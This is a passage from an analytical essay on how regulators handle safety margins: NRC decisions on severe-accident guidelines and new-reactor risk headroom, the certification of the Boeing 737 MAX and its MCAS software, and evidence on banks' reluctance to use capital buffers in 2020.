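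This fairly answers anyone who assumed that the guidelines were as neglected in 2015 as in 2011, but it is much weaker evidence about 2025 or 2035. The plants made their repairs just after an accident, while the NRC was openly considering a rule, and the earlier neglect began after the agency stopped checking.

Commissioner Kristine Svinicki objected mainly to the staff's method. The agency's policy allowed unquantified factors to change a decision only in rare cases, and Svinicki did not think this was such a case. If an unmeasured gain in defense in depth could outweigh unfavorable figures, the NRC could justify any safety requirement.

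Commissioner William Ostendorff relied on a long-standing policy that lets the NRC accept a voluntary program in place of a rule, even if the rule would pass the backfit test, unless adequate protection is in question. He reasoned that adequate protection did not require the guidelines, so the industry could go on running the program itself. If the Commission wanted a rule anyway, the staff would have to show that the benefits justified it, and he thought they had given unmeasured factors more weight than the numbers they had.

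Baran was the only one of the four commissioners to vote for the requirement. After the 2011 inspections, Baran wrote, the agency could not be confident that every plant would voluntarily maintain its guidelines. In 2012 the NRC had ordered plants to have portable equipment for coping with a long loss of power, and had treated this as a matter of adequate protection. Operators dealing with a damaged core would need the guidelines to use that equipment well, so it made little sense to require the equipment but leave the guidelines optional. Baran also argued that being able to measure one or two benefits should not stop the agency from considering the rest.

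The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had told the Commission that the rule would not make plants do anything they weren't already doing. Baran cited this testimony on cost and concluded that the rule would bring a substantial safety benefit at little or no cost.

That conclusion is too quick, because it compares the full benefit of having guidelines with only the extra cost of requiring them. If every plant would maintain its guidelines anyway, a rule adds almost no cost or benefit. But if upkeep costs a plant $50,000 a year and one plant in five would neglect it without a rule, the rule costs the average plant $10,000 a year, plus paperwork, and the public gains a fifth of the value of having well-kept guidelines at every plant. Apart from the paperwork, the rule is worth its cost exactly when maintaining the guidelines is. The industry's testimony therefore didn't settle the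 matter for either side. The answer depended on how much well-kept guidelines reduced the harm from an accident, which nobody had measured.

### Written promises that inspectors can check

The Commission left the program voluntary but brought it back under inspection, which Burns, Ostendorff and Baran had all wanted. The industry had offered that each site would promise in writing to maintain its guidelines, integrate them with its emergency procedures, adopt revisions promptly and control any changes. All operating plants filed such commitments.

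In its reply to public comments on the rule, the NRC described how inspections might work. An inspector who found a problem would first ask whether the plant had failed to meet a legal requirement or a standard it had set for itself, such as a written commitment, and whether it could have foreseen and prevented the failure. If the problem was more than minor, the inspector could record a "finding", which would count in the agency's overall assessment of the plant. The inspector could record a violation for a broken commitment only if the problem also affected equipment or procedures covered by a regulation, because a violation means breaking something legally binding.

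Inspectors had already issued four findings of this kind after the 2011 inspections, all at "green", the lowest of the agency's four levels. The main change was that inspectors would now check the guidelines regularly. The written promise also gives the NRC a possible way to force a repair, since the backfit rule lets it hold a plant to a written commitment without a cost test. An owner can still revise the guidelines without permission, but can no longer let them lapse unnoticed. Regular inspections address the neglect found in 2011 fairly directly, because those plants had gone for years without either a binding rule or regular inspections, and the lack of inspections alone could explain much of the neglect.

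In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015), Edwin Lyman, a senior scientist at the advocacy group, objected that the NRC was letting the industry regulate itself. He argued that emergency plans are worthless unless plants develop them rigorously, maintain them and practice them, and that the NRC's cost-benefit method did not count the true cost of an accident like Fukushima. The group also predicted that the NRC would be unable to review the plans or cite plants for bad ones. It was right about citations, but the planned inspections show that it was too pessimistic about reviews.

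The group repeated its case when the NRC invited comments on the proposed rule. It noted that the agency requires the emergency procedures developed after Three Mile Island, and that in 2011 the accident guidelines were missing from the control rooms of more than 10% of reactors. The NRC made no change, replying that the Commission had already considered all the important information. The final rule, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), took effect in September 2019 without the guidelines. It turned the agency's 2012 orders on power loss and on monitoring water levels in spent fuel pools into general regulations. The NRC expected this to cost only about $110,000 per site, because plants had already done most of the work.

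### Extra features for new reactors

The 2015 draft rule would also have required companies applying to build new types of reactor to include design features that let the plant cope for longer after losing its power supply, with less reliance on people taking the right action. This would have given operators more time to work out what was going wrong.

Baran also supported this. The backfit rule did not prevent it, because the requirement would have covered only future designs. Baran cited the rule on airliner impacts as a precedent, but the NRC now proposes to drop that rule. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records "significant and adverse comments" on the proposal, and the Commission has asked to see the final version before publication.

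The other three commissioners voted against the new design requirement. Burns and Ostendorff preferred to state what a plant must achieve after an extreme event and let the designer choose how. Ostendorff saw no compelling reason to hold new reactors to a higher standard than existing ones. Svinicki agreed with an NRC staff member who had formally objected that the proposal was arbitrary and ambiguous. She also complained that the staff had added it to the rule without first asking the Commission to consider the policy.

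The complaint about ambiguity is strong, since a designer can't easily tell when a plant relies on people as little as possible. The argument for equal standards is more doubtful. As Baran noted, improvements cost less at the design stage, so a measure that fails a cost test at an old plant may pass at a new one. Lyman objected that the NRC was giving up a chance to ensure new US reactors would be better protected than current ones. The Commission's policy statement on advanced reactors still encourages designers to include such features but leaves the choice to them.

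### How much margin may a safer reactor spend?

The staff had raised a related question five years earlier in the NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010), known as SECY-10-0121. They wanted to know whether the owner of a new reactor that was safer than the Commission's goal could later reduce that extra safety. The goal is a *core damage frequency*, or estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the core, below 1 in 10,000. Designers were reporting frequencies of 1 in a million or less for most new designs.

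An owner might want to keep backup equipment out of service for longer, test it less often or inspect fewer pipes for ordinary business reasons. The NRC uses Regulatory Guide 1.174 to help decide how much extra risk to accept from changes like these. The guide treated an increase in core damage frequency as "very small" if it was less than 1 per million per year. The staff were concerned that this limit came from the Commission's safety goals and took no account of how safe the plant had been before.

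Take a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 per million, and a change right at the limit:

0.1 + 1 = 1.1 per million

The risk is now eleven times as high. At an older plant with a frequency of 50 per million, the same change would raise it to 51, or by 2%. The new plant is still far safer than the old one and about 90 times better than the goal. The change used 1 per million of its 99.9 per million of headroom, or about 1%.

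Both descriptions are correct, and which one seems more important depends on what the extra safety is for. The change matters very little if the public is entitled only to the goal, but if the NRC approved the reactor partly because it was so safe, the change has removed most of what set it apart. Changes can also add up. Ten at the limit would raise the plant's risk to 10.1 per million, 101 times the original, and the plant would still meet the goal comfortably. The guide calls for tracking the combined effect of changes, but Commissioner George Apostolakis noted that it set no numerical limit on that effect. The guide also requires, among other conditions, that a change preserve defense in depth and sufficient safety margins, so the owner could not justify a change by the risk figures alone.

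The NRC's inspection system had the same weakness, because it grades many problems by how much they raise the core damage frequency. A very safe reactor could therefore deteriorate a lot relative to its original level of safety before the agency stepped in.

The staff offered three options. The NRC could keep its existing limits, which would reward companies that built safer reactors with more freedom in operating them. It could set lower numerical limits for new reactors, which would protect their extra safety but leave the owner of a safer plant with less freedom than the owner of an older one. Or it could work out changes to its guidance that would prevent a "significant decrease" in safety without discouraging safer designs. The staff recommended the third option, and the advisory committee agreed. Industry representatives wanted no change. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists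 thought it was too early to choose, but argued that the public should get the benefit of safer reactors through stricter limits.

### The 2011 decision

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) gives the commissioners' reasons. Commissioner William Magwood most openly defended using up margin. Magwood wrote that companies build in room for future changes, and that the NRC had routinely let existing plants use some of their margin to produce more power. Magwood saw no reason to stop this at new plants that would remain far safer than old ones. But Magwood also doubted that owners would reduce safety much, and asked what incentive they would have to do so. Owners do have an incentive, because using margin to produce more power gives them more electricity to sell.

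Ostendorff believed that owners should maintain the extra safety but opposed requiring it by regulation. Companies had applied for licenses expecting the NRC to judge new reactors by its existing goals, and he thought the agency should not turn the industry's more ambitious targets into requirements. In 1990, the Commission had rejected a similar staff proposal to make the core damage goal ten times stricter. Turning a designer's own low risk figure into its legal limit would be a clear example of the ratchet effect.

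However, Ostendorff warned that the Commission might reconsider if owners significantly eroded their margins. The Commission had given a similar warning in 1997, when it certified a new boiling water reactor and said it expected the industry to help preserve the design's extra safety. Such a warning lets owners keep the headroom but gives them a reason to be careful. It works best if owners know what counts as significant erosion, but Svinicki and Apostolakis both pointed out that nobody had defined it.

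Chairman Gregory Jaczko raised a different difficulty. The NRC's safety goals compare the risk from reactors with the other risks people face. If those other risks fall, the goals stay the same but the agency may need to tighten the figures it derives from them. An unchanged reactor could then have less headroom.

Apostolakis, who supported the staff, warned that the low figures might not be reliable. They left out risks from earthquakes, tornadoes and other hazards that depend on the site. Risk studies of existing plants had similar omissions until the early 1980s. If these hazards add 5 per million to the risk of the plant in the example, the same change raises its risk from 5.1 to 6.1 per million, or about 20%. The increase looks much less alarming only because the plant was already riskier than its owner believed.

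The Commission issued its decision on March 2, 2011, nine days before the Fukushima earthquake. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), the Commission found the existing goals and guidance sufficient for new plants and stated that reactors with larger margins should have more operating flexibility than current ones. It also told the staff to test this approach with industry and other outside participants by working through realistic changes and equipment problems on paper.

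In the exercises, the staff found no potentially significant loss of the extra safety from changes that owners might request. That is reassuring, but the staff reached this result in light of the Commission's decision to keep its existing goals. The exercises could show that other safeguards would limit what an owner could do, but not whether the goals were the right standard for judging a loss.

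The results for inspections were less reassuring. The staff concluded that the risk thresholds were generally suitable, but one of the agency's main indicators, which tracks the reliability of important safety systems, would be largely ineffective for new designs that use pumps and other active equipment. A meaningful version might not be possible for designs that rely on natural forces such as gravity. The staff suggested adding fixed limits that did not depend on risk calculations, such as limits on how long equipment could stay out of service. They also found the gap in the rules on removing severe accident features, which the July 2026 licensing proposal would close. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2012), the Commission approved a plan to deal with that gap in future designs.

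### Part 53, the 2026 rule for new reactors

The NRC approved new licensing rules, called Part 53, on March 25, 2026. They took effect on April 29, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Congress had ordered the agency to write rules for many kinds of reactor, since the older rules were written for large plants cooled by ordinary water. Companies can choose between Part 53 and the older rules.

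The federal regulation *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026) sets a radiation limit for the standard set of accidents that a design must be able to handle. A person standing at the edge of the site for any two hours after a release begins must not receive more than 25 rem. If a designer can show that the dose would be 5 rem, the design has 20 rem of headroom.

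For other accidents, including rarer and more severe ones, the rule has no such figure. The applicant must propose measures of overall risk and targets for them, which must be "acceptable" to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". An early draft contained specific risk measures and targets, and a facility safety program. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) explains that the agency left them out to reduce costs because it judged that it could still protect public health and safety without them. Without set targets, designers of unusual reactors have more freedom to argue their case, but the NRC also has more discretion. A designer can't know how much margin a reactor has until the agency has accepted a target.

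Owners must update their risk analysis at least every five years, so a gradual loss of safety should show up in their own figures. That loss would not automatically break the law. In its instructions to staff on Part 53, the NRC had said that plants should not be required to show continuously that they meet the risk measures. The measures were to inform the original license and later decisions, such as whether to approve a change. Regardless of the calculated risk, the rule does not allow a plant's safety case for these accidents to depend entirely on one piece of equipment, one human action or one procedure, however reliable it seems.

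An earlier draft of Part 53 dealt more directly with the use of extra margin. Its section 53.470 would have let a designer choose to meet stricter limits than the law required and use the extra margin to justify more flexible operation, as long as that margin was maintained. In the eCFR, that section is now marked "Reserved" and has no text. The NRC can still make a particular safety feature binding by writing it into a plant's license, but section 53.470 no longer sets terms for exchanging extra margin for flexibility.

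## The Boeing 737 MAX, approved as a change to a 1967 design

Unlike early reactor builders, airliner manufacturers have requirements that mostly stay fixed while they work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges a design against the rules in force on the day the company applied. A company that modifies an approved design may also follow some older rules. Boeing did so with the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

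### Which year's rules apply

A *type certificate* is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and the *certification basis* is the set of rules the design must meet. A company that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate. The *changed product rule*, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which year's rules apply to each part of the changed design. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) introduced the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones.

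The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the change and any areas it affects to meet the rules in force on the application date, with three main exceptions. Older rules may still apply if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or to any part of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect. They may also apply to an affected part if the FAA finds that meeting the newer rule would be impractical or "would not contribute materially to the level of safety". An application to change an airliner lasts five years. If the FAA hasn't approved the change by then, the company must use a later date and meet the rules in force then.

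The last exception resembles the cost test in the nuclear backfit rule, except that an aircraft manufacturer has to justify avoiding a new requirement, whereas the NRC has to justify imposing one on an existing plant.

The FAA never meant companies to recertify the whole aircraft. In 2012 it replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the new wording matched what the agency had always intended and done.

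Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model, the 737 NG. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, so current rules applied unless Boeing obtained exceptions. It obtained them for about 40 regulations, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The finished plane had to meet a mixture of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between.

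### The crew-alerting standard

One exception concerned how the cockpit warns pilots that something has failed. Most airliner types certified since 1982 have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the 737 does not. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not comply with the latest version of the alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, and that a compliant design would resemble those on newer Boeing planes.

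The presentation proposed arguing that compliance was impractical because it would cost too much for the safety it added, an argument the FAA later accepted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that the presentation also included a request for help from finance staff on "how to structure our cost story". Part of the cost was pilot training, because a new alerting system might have required simulator time for NG pilots switching to the MAX, which Boeing wanted to avoid.

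The MAX still had to meet much of the current alerting rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that this included the rule's opening paragraph, which requires that pilots be able to understand alerts even when several come at once. The exception covered more specific requirements, such as attracting attention through at least two senses and suppressing inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. The panel needed considerable background knowledge to work this out, because the plane's certificate did not clearly state which parts of the rule applied.

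Some experts told reporters that a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion in the two cockpits. That is plausible, since both crews faced several alerts at once, but nobody has shown that such a system would have prevented either crash.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, a plane can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them on any flight.

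Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed maneuvers that airline pilots rarely make, and limited it to moving the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported both limits, citing Boeing's requirements documents.

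The larger limit made the plane depend much more on quick pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time an unwanted movement would reach

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. At the same speed, a version limited to 0.6 degrees would stop by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot had to do anything. A version limited to 2.5 degrees could keep going for more than 9 seconds. Flight recorders from the two crashes show first automatic movements of 10 and 9 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. In other words, MCAS used roughly its full new range.

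MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had assumed that the crew would fully undo each movement before the next, and so concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. This was more than three years before Boeing enlarged the system's range. Boeing recorded the finding in internal documents but didn't tell the FAA.

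The investigations seem to differ on whether Boeing reassessed the danger after the 2016 change. The NTSB records that pilots tried the revised system in a simulator and that Boeing kept its hazard rating of "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the written safety assessment since a version of the software that worked only at high speed, and found no documented safety analysis of any later version. Both accounts can be true if the simulator sessions confirmed the old rating and nobody reopened the analysis behind it. Boeing's reason for not reopening it was that it considered high speed the critical case.

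In the simulator sessions, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of the two planes that crashed therefore had to recognize the stabilizer's movement among several other problems, which the pilots in the simulator didn't face.

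### Who spent the margin and who checked

Boeing had built a safer MCAS before. The version on its Air Force refueling tanker used at least two sensors, activated only once, had limited power to push the nose down, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. As Boeing and the FAA applied the rules, a "major" rating did not require a second sensor on the MAX, so Boeing could leave out that safety margin above the minimum. The 0.6-degree limit was also a margin above the minimum, and Boeing gave it up to fix the low-speed handling problem.

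However, the rating that gave Boeing this freedom depended on Boeing's own assumptions about pilots. If the company had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, FAA guidance on single failures would have called for a design that could survive a faulty sensor. A designer that classifies its own hazards partly sets the minimum it must meet, and if it rates a hazard too low, its design will appear to have more margin above that minimum than it does.

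The FAA was supposed to catch such errors, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. That Boeing unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents covering MCAS for its own review, then handed their approval to the Boeing unit a few months before certification. The international panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

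On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the enlarged MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider range many times, and that FAA staff watched the new version in test flights. But Boeing had not updated the certification plans, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered across documents that went to different groups. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules.

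### Old rules and unreviewed changes

The MAX case involved two failures that need different remedies. Because the plane was approved under an old certificate, old rules allowed Boeing to keep an alerting system that a new aircraft type could not have had. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful late in the project without a new safety assessment, which could have happened on a completely new airliner.

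This distinction helps with the dispute over whether the MAX should have needed a new certificate. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether a new certificate would have brought more scrutiny or a safer plane, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let the plane avoid newer safety rules. The engineer is right about the alerts, but the experts have a good case on MCAS, since a new certificate would not by itself have made Boeing update its assessment in 2016.

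The failures overlapped. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of documents for the 737 NG, which is partly why the description of MCAS was so fragmented. The changed product rule also directed attention away from the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing hadn't changed them and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change". But the sensors affected MCAS, and the danger came from the combination. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that companies also have to examine "areas affecting a change", which would help with unexpected interactions regardless of which year's rules applied.

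A regulator can handle late changes by requiring a new review each time, or by agreeing in advance which changes don't need one, as some do for medical AI devices. Either way, someone would have had to decide in 2016 whether going from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was within the limits.

### Reasons to keep rules stable

Stable rules spare designers the rework that made US reactors expensive. According to the international panel's dates, Boeing applied in June 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017, just within the five-year limit. If every new rule in that period had applied automatically, Boeing might have had to redesign parts it had already tested, and late redesigns carry their own risks.

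Exceptions can also encourage improvement. If changing one part brought the whole aircraft under current rules, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old designs alone, including parts they could make safer. But exceptions also give manufacturers a financial reason to stretch an old design further than they should. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new airliner would cost Boeing about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for fitting new engines to the 737. The panel noted that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a design had become too old to take advantage of newer safety rules, and recommended that it develop some.

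Boeing mainly argued that pilots who knew the NG might be confused by different alerts on the MAX, especially if they flew both. This is a real safety concern, but the panel pointed out that it assumes MAX pilots have flown the NG. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, had not bought any 737 model before the MAX, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

The service record is the best evidence for the system as a whole. Boeing had delivered more than 9,000 earlier 737s, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in over ten years. But the earlier 737s did not have MCAS. A long service record is a good reason to keep existing parts, but it is weak evidence of how they will behave when connected to something new.

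The prospect of huge losses did not make Boeing keep a wider safety margin either. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, far more than it had saved by not designing a new plane.

### The 2020 reform and the last two MAX models

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed both failures. Manufacturers must now give the FAA the details of any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. A manufacturer would now have to report an expansion like the one in 2016. The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern crew-alerting system.

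Two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still waiting for approval as that date approached. Boeing argued, much as it had about the NG, that giving them different alerts from the MAX 8 and 9 would make the family less safe. In December 2022 Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the 2020 law. In return, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These requirements cover the whole MAX family, and airlines will have three years from the MAX 10's certification to refit planes already in service.

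The extension showed manufacturers that Congress may move a deadline when a large company is about to miss it. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because the original deadline would have brought full modern alerting to two models but done nothing for the MAX planes already flying, while the new terms bring smaller improvements to all MAX planes. At the start of 2026, the FAA had not certified either model, and Boeing expected both approvals that year.

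Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. The 2020 law required the FAA to reexamine the rule with foreign regulators, and the agency chartered an advisory committee in April 2024. The committee's December 2024 report recommended new definitions of a significant change. The FAA asked for more information, and in July 2026 the committee replied with an addendum from five working groups, one of which covered the exception for impractical requirements (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2026). That exception was still in the regulation in mid-August 2026.

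## Bank capital buffers that banks were free to use

Boeing gave up safety margins that the FAA would probably have wanted it to keep. Bank regulators had the opposite problem when the pandemic began in 2020. They urged banks to draw on a capital buffer meant for such a crisis, but many banks preferred not to. Economists could measure what these banks did instead because large banks report the size of their buffers and regulators hold records of millions of loans.

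### Capital, the minimum and the buffer

A bank's *capital* is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. When borrowers fail to repay, the loss reduces capital first, and depositors are in danger only once the capital is gone. Regulators care most about core capital, or *common equity tier 1*, which is mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. They divide it by the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. For example, a business loan might count at full value and a government bond at zero.

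After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, agreed on stricter standards known as Basel III. These require core capital of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank falls below that, regulators start to restructure it or wind it up. Basel III also adds a *conservation buffer* of another 2.5% above the minimum. A bank that falls into the buffer breaks no law, but it must limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt its capital. In Europe the limits also cover interest on some bonds.

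Many banks have further buffers, for example because their failure would endanger the whole financial system. In 2020, the United States replaced the fixed conservation buffer with one that depends on each bank's stress test results but can't go below 2.5%.

Most banks also keep their own cushion of capital above all the buffers. UK banks' cushions totalled about 2% of their risk-weighted assets, according to the December 2025 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. A bank faces penalties for using the buffer but not for using the cushion. Both are headroom, although bank economists usually use the word only for the cushion.

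Left alone, banks tend to let their capital ratios fall in good years and restore them in bad years by lending less, which makes recessions worse. Basel III was meant to get banks to build up buffers in good years and use them in bad years to absorb losses while they kept lending.

### One bank's loss

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $8 billion of core capital, a ratio of 8%. The minimum takes up $4.5 billion, the conservation buffer $2.5 billion, and the bank's own cushion is the remaining $1 billion. It then loses $2 billion on bad loans. If we ignore the small effect of the loss on the assets, the new ratio is

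(8 − 2) / 100 = 6%

The bank is still $1.5 billion above the minimum, but it is $1 billion into the buffer. One option is to stay there, accept the limits on dividends and go on lending. Its $6 billion would be enough to meet the minimum until its risk-weighted assets reached

6 / 0.045 = $133 billion

so it could lend businesses another $33 billion if no other rule stopped it. Alternatively, it can leave the buffer by shrinking until $6 billion is 7% of its assets:

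6 / 0.07 = $86 billion

To restore its capital ratio by shrinking, a bank with a $1 billion capital shortfall would have to let about $14 billion of business loans run off without renewing them. It could also sell new shares or wait for profits, but both are difficult in a crisis. A bank that expects a loss may start shrinking before the loss occurs.

### What banks did in 2020

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank told banks that they could use their buffers, and the Basel Committee repeated the message in June. European supervisors also asked banks to suspend dividends.

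Banks in several countries drew on their buffers, but American banks did not. By the third quarter of the pandemic, the average cushion at 16 large US banks had returned to about its earlier size. This doesn't prove that the banks were reluctant to use their buffers, because a bank with small losses doesn't need its buffer, and governments were spending heavily to support borrowers. A better test is whether banks that started the pandemic close to the buffer behaved differently from those with more room.

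Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022), in *Caution*, ran this test for the ECB with the euro area's credit register, which covers company loans above €25,000. They started with roughly 30 million loans and compared lending in the second half of 2019 with the second half of 2020. They counted a bank as close to the buffer if its cushion was in the bottom quarter, which meant below about 2.6% of risk-weighted assets. Because many firms borrow from several banks, they could compare how much the same firm borrowed from a bank close to the buffer and from one further away.

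Banks close to the buffer lent about 3.5% less than the others. They were less profitable and had more bad loans, which might have made them cautious anyway, so the researchers matched each one with similar banks that had larger cushions. This cut the comparison group from 282 banks to 76 and raised the estimate to 9.2%. The gap remained when they matched banks by overall capital ratio, which suggests that closeness to the buffer mattered, not just low capital. They also reran the analysis as if the pandemic had begun in mid-2019 and found no significant effect.

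Firms that had relied on banks close to the buffer couldn't fully replace the lost credit. Their total borrowing was about 2.5% lower than that of similar firms, and they cut their staff by nearly 1% more.

The result was weaker when Couaillier and colleagues used the exact size of the cushion instead of dividing banks into two groups. Each extra percentage point was associated with only 0.6% more lending. When firms with only one bank were included, the figure fell to 0.3% and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps banks react mainly when they are near the threshold, in which case the size of a comfortable cushion would make little difference.

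### The American study

Berrospide, Gupta and Seay found a larger effect in the United States in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs* (2024). They used 413,953 observations from confidential Federal Reserve data on credit commitments of at least $1 million from 16 banks between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2020. They split the banks at the median cushion of 2.14% of risk-weighted assets.

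During the pandemic, banks with smaller cushions cut the annual growth of credit to small private firms by about 10 percentage points more than other banks. Average growth across all borrowers and quarters was 4.3%. These banks didn't cut credit to their large public clients, whose business was more valuable to them. The small firms don't look like bad risks, since their annual profits averaged about 15% of their assets before the pandemic. Employment grew about 2% a year more slowly in industries and counties with borrowers from the banks with smaller cushions.

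The study's other headline figure is that small firms at these banks were up to 11% more likely to lose their lender, but the 11 points measure how much worse small private firms fared than other borrowers. In the same regression, those other borrowers were about 7 points less likely to leave a bank if it had a small cushion, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that small firms were about 4 points more likely to leave a bank with a small cushion than one with a larger cushion. The study also counted firms as leaving when they dropped out of the Fed's data, which could happen because their credit fell below $1 million.

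The two groups of banks differed in more than their cushions. Those with smaller cushions were mostly huge banks with trading and investment banking businesses, while the others were regional banks that relied more on deposits. The groups' average cushions were also less than a percentage point apart, at 1.65% and 2.59%. The researchers controlled for size, funding and profitability, and the two groups had followed similar trends before 2020, but with only sixteen banks it is hard to be sure that the difference in cushions caused the result. The euro-area study has many more banks and is better evidence on this point.

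### Weak demand and government support

Lending can also fall because firms want fewer loans. The euro-area comparison accounts for this fairly well, because a firm that wants less credit will usually want less from all its banks. Nearly all the small American firms had only one bank, so Berrospide and colleagues compared firms of similar size in the same industry and county. They also looked at firms whose credit lines expired in the second quarter of 2020. The firms had agreed on those dates well before anyone knew about the pandemic, so the dates had little to do with how much they wanted to borrow. Banks with smaller cushions cut credit growth to these firms by about 34 percentage points more than other banks did. A bank can decline to renew an expiring loan without breaking a contract, so a bank that wanted to shrink would probably start there.

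Government support is harder to separate out. Many European governments guaranteed new business loans, which let banks lend using very little capital because a guaranteed loan adds little to risk-weighted assets. In a later draft, Couaillier and colleagues found that banks close to the buffer were more likely to make such loans. Firms with guaranteed loans made up for the credit they had lost, but the guarantees had no detectable effect on jobs. The same draft shows that banks close to the buffer cut lending further if they had promised customers large credit lines, since a line uses much more capital once the customer draws on it.

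Support measures also shielded banks from much of the loss that the buffers were meant to absorb. The 2020 evidence therefore shows how banks behave when they fear large losses, and may be a poor guide to how they would behave once they had taken those losses.

The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) had a wider scope, covering lending and market reactions for capital buffers, along with liquidity buffers and the accounting rules for expected losses. According to the Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*, there were "some indications" that banks with larger cushions lent more, and temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending. But the evidence was "not very conclusive", partly because it was hard to separate the effects of Basel III from those of government support. The evaluation also isn't fully independent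 of the European research, since one of its annexes is an ECB study of the same question. MLex's *Bank buffer usability* (2022) reported that the Committee thought it was too early to change policy.

### Why banks stayed out of the buffer

Berrospide and colleagues conclude that banks treated the buffers as "de facto minimum requirements". If so, a 2.5% buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum is in practice close to a 7% minimum. The studies support the view that banks tend to treat buffers this way, although a 3.5% cut in lending is much milder than what a bank would do to avoid falling below the real minimum.

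The evidence doesn't show which consequence banks were avoiding. The limits on dividends are the obvious candidate. Banks close to the buffer still lent less after European supervisors had asked banks to stop paying dividends in 2020, but they may have wanted to be ready to pay as soon as the request was lifted. They may also have worried that investors and credit rating agencies would see using the buffer as a sign of weakness, that supervisors would watch them more closely, or that they would have to rebuild the buffer too quickly.

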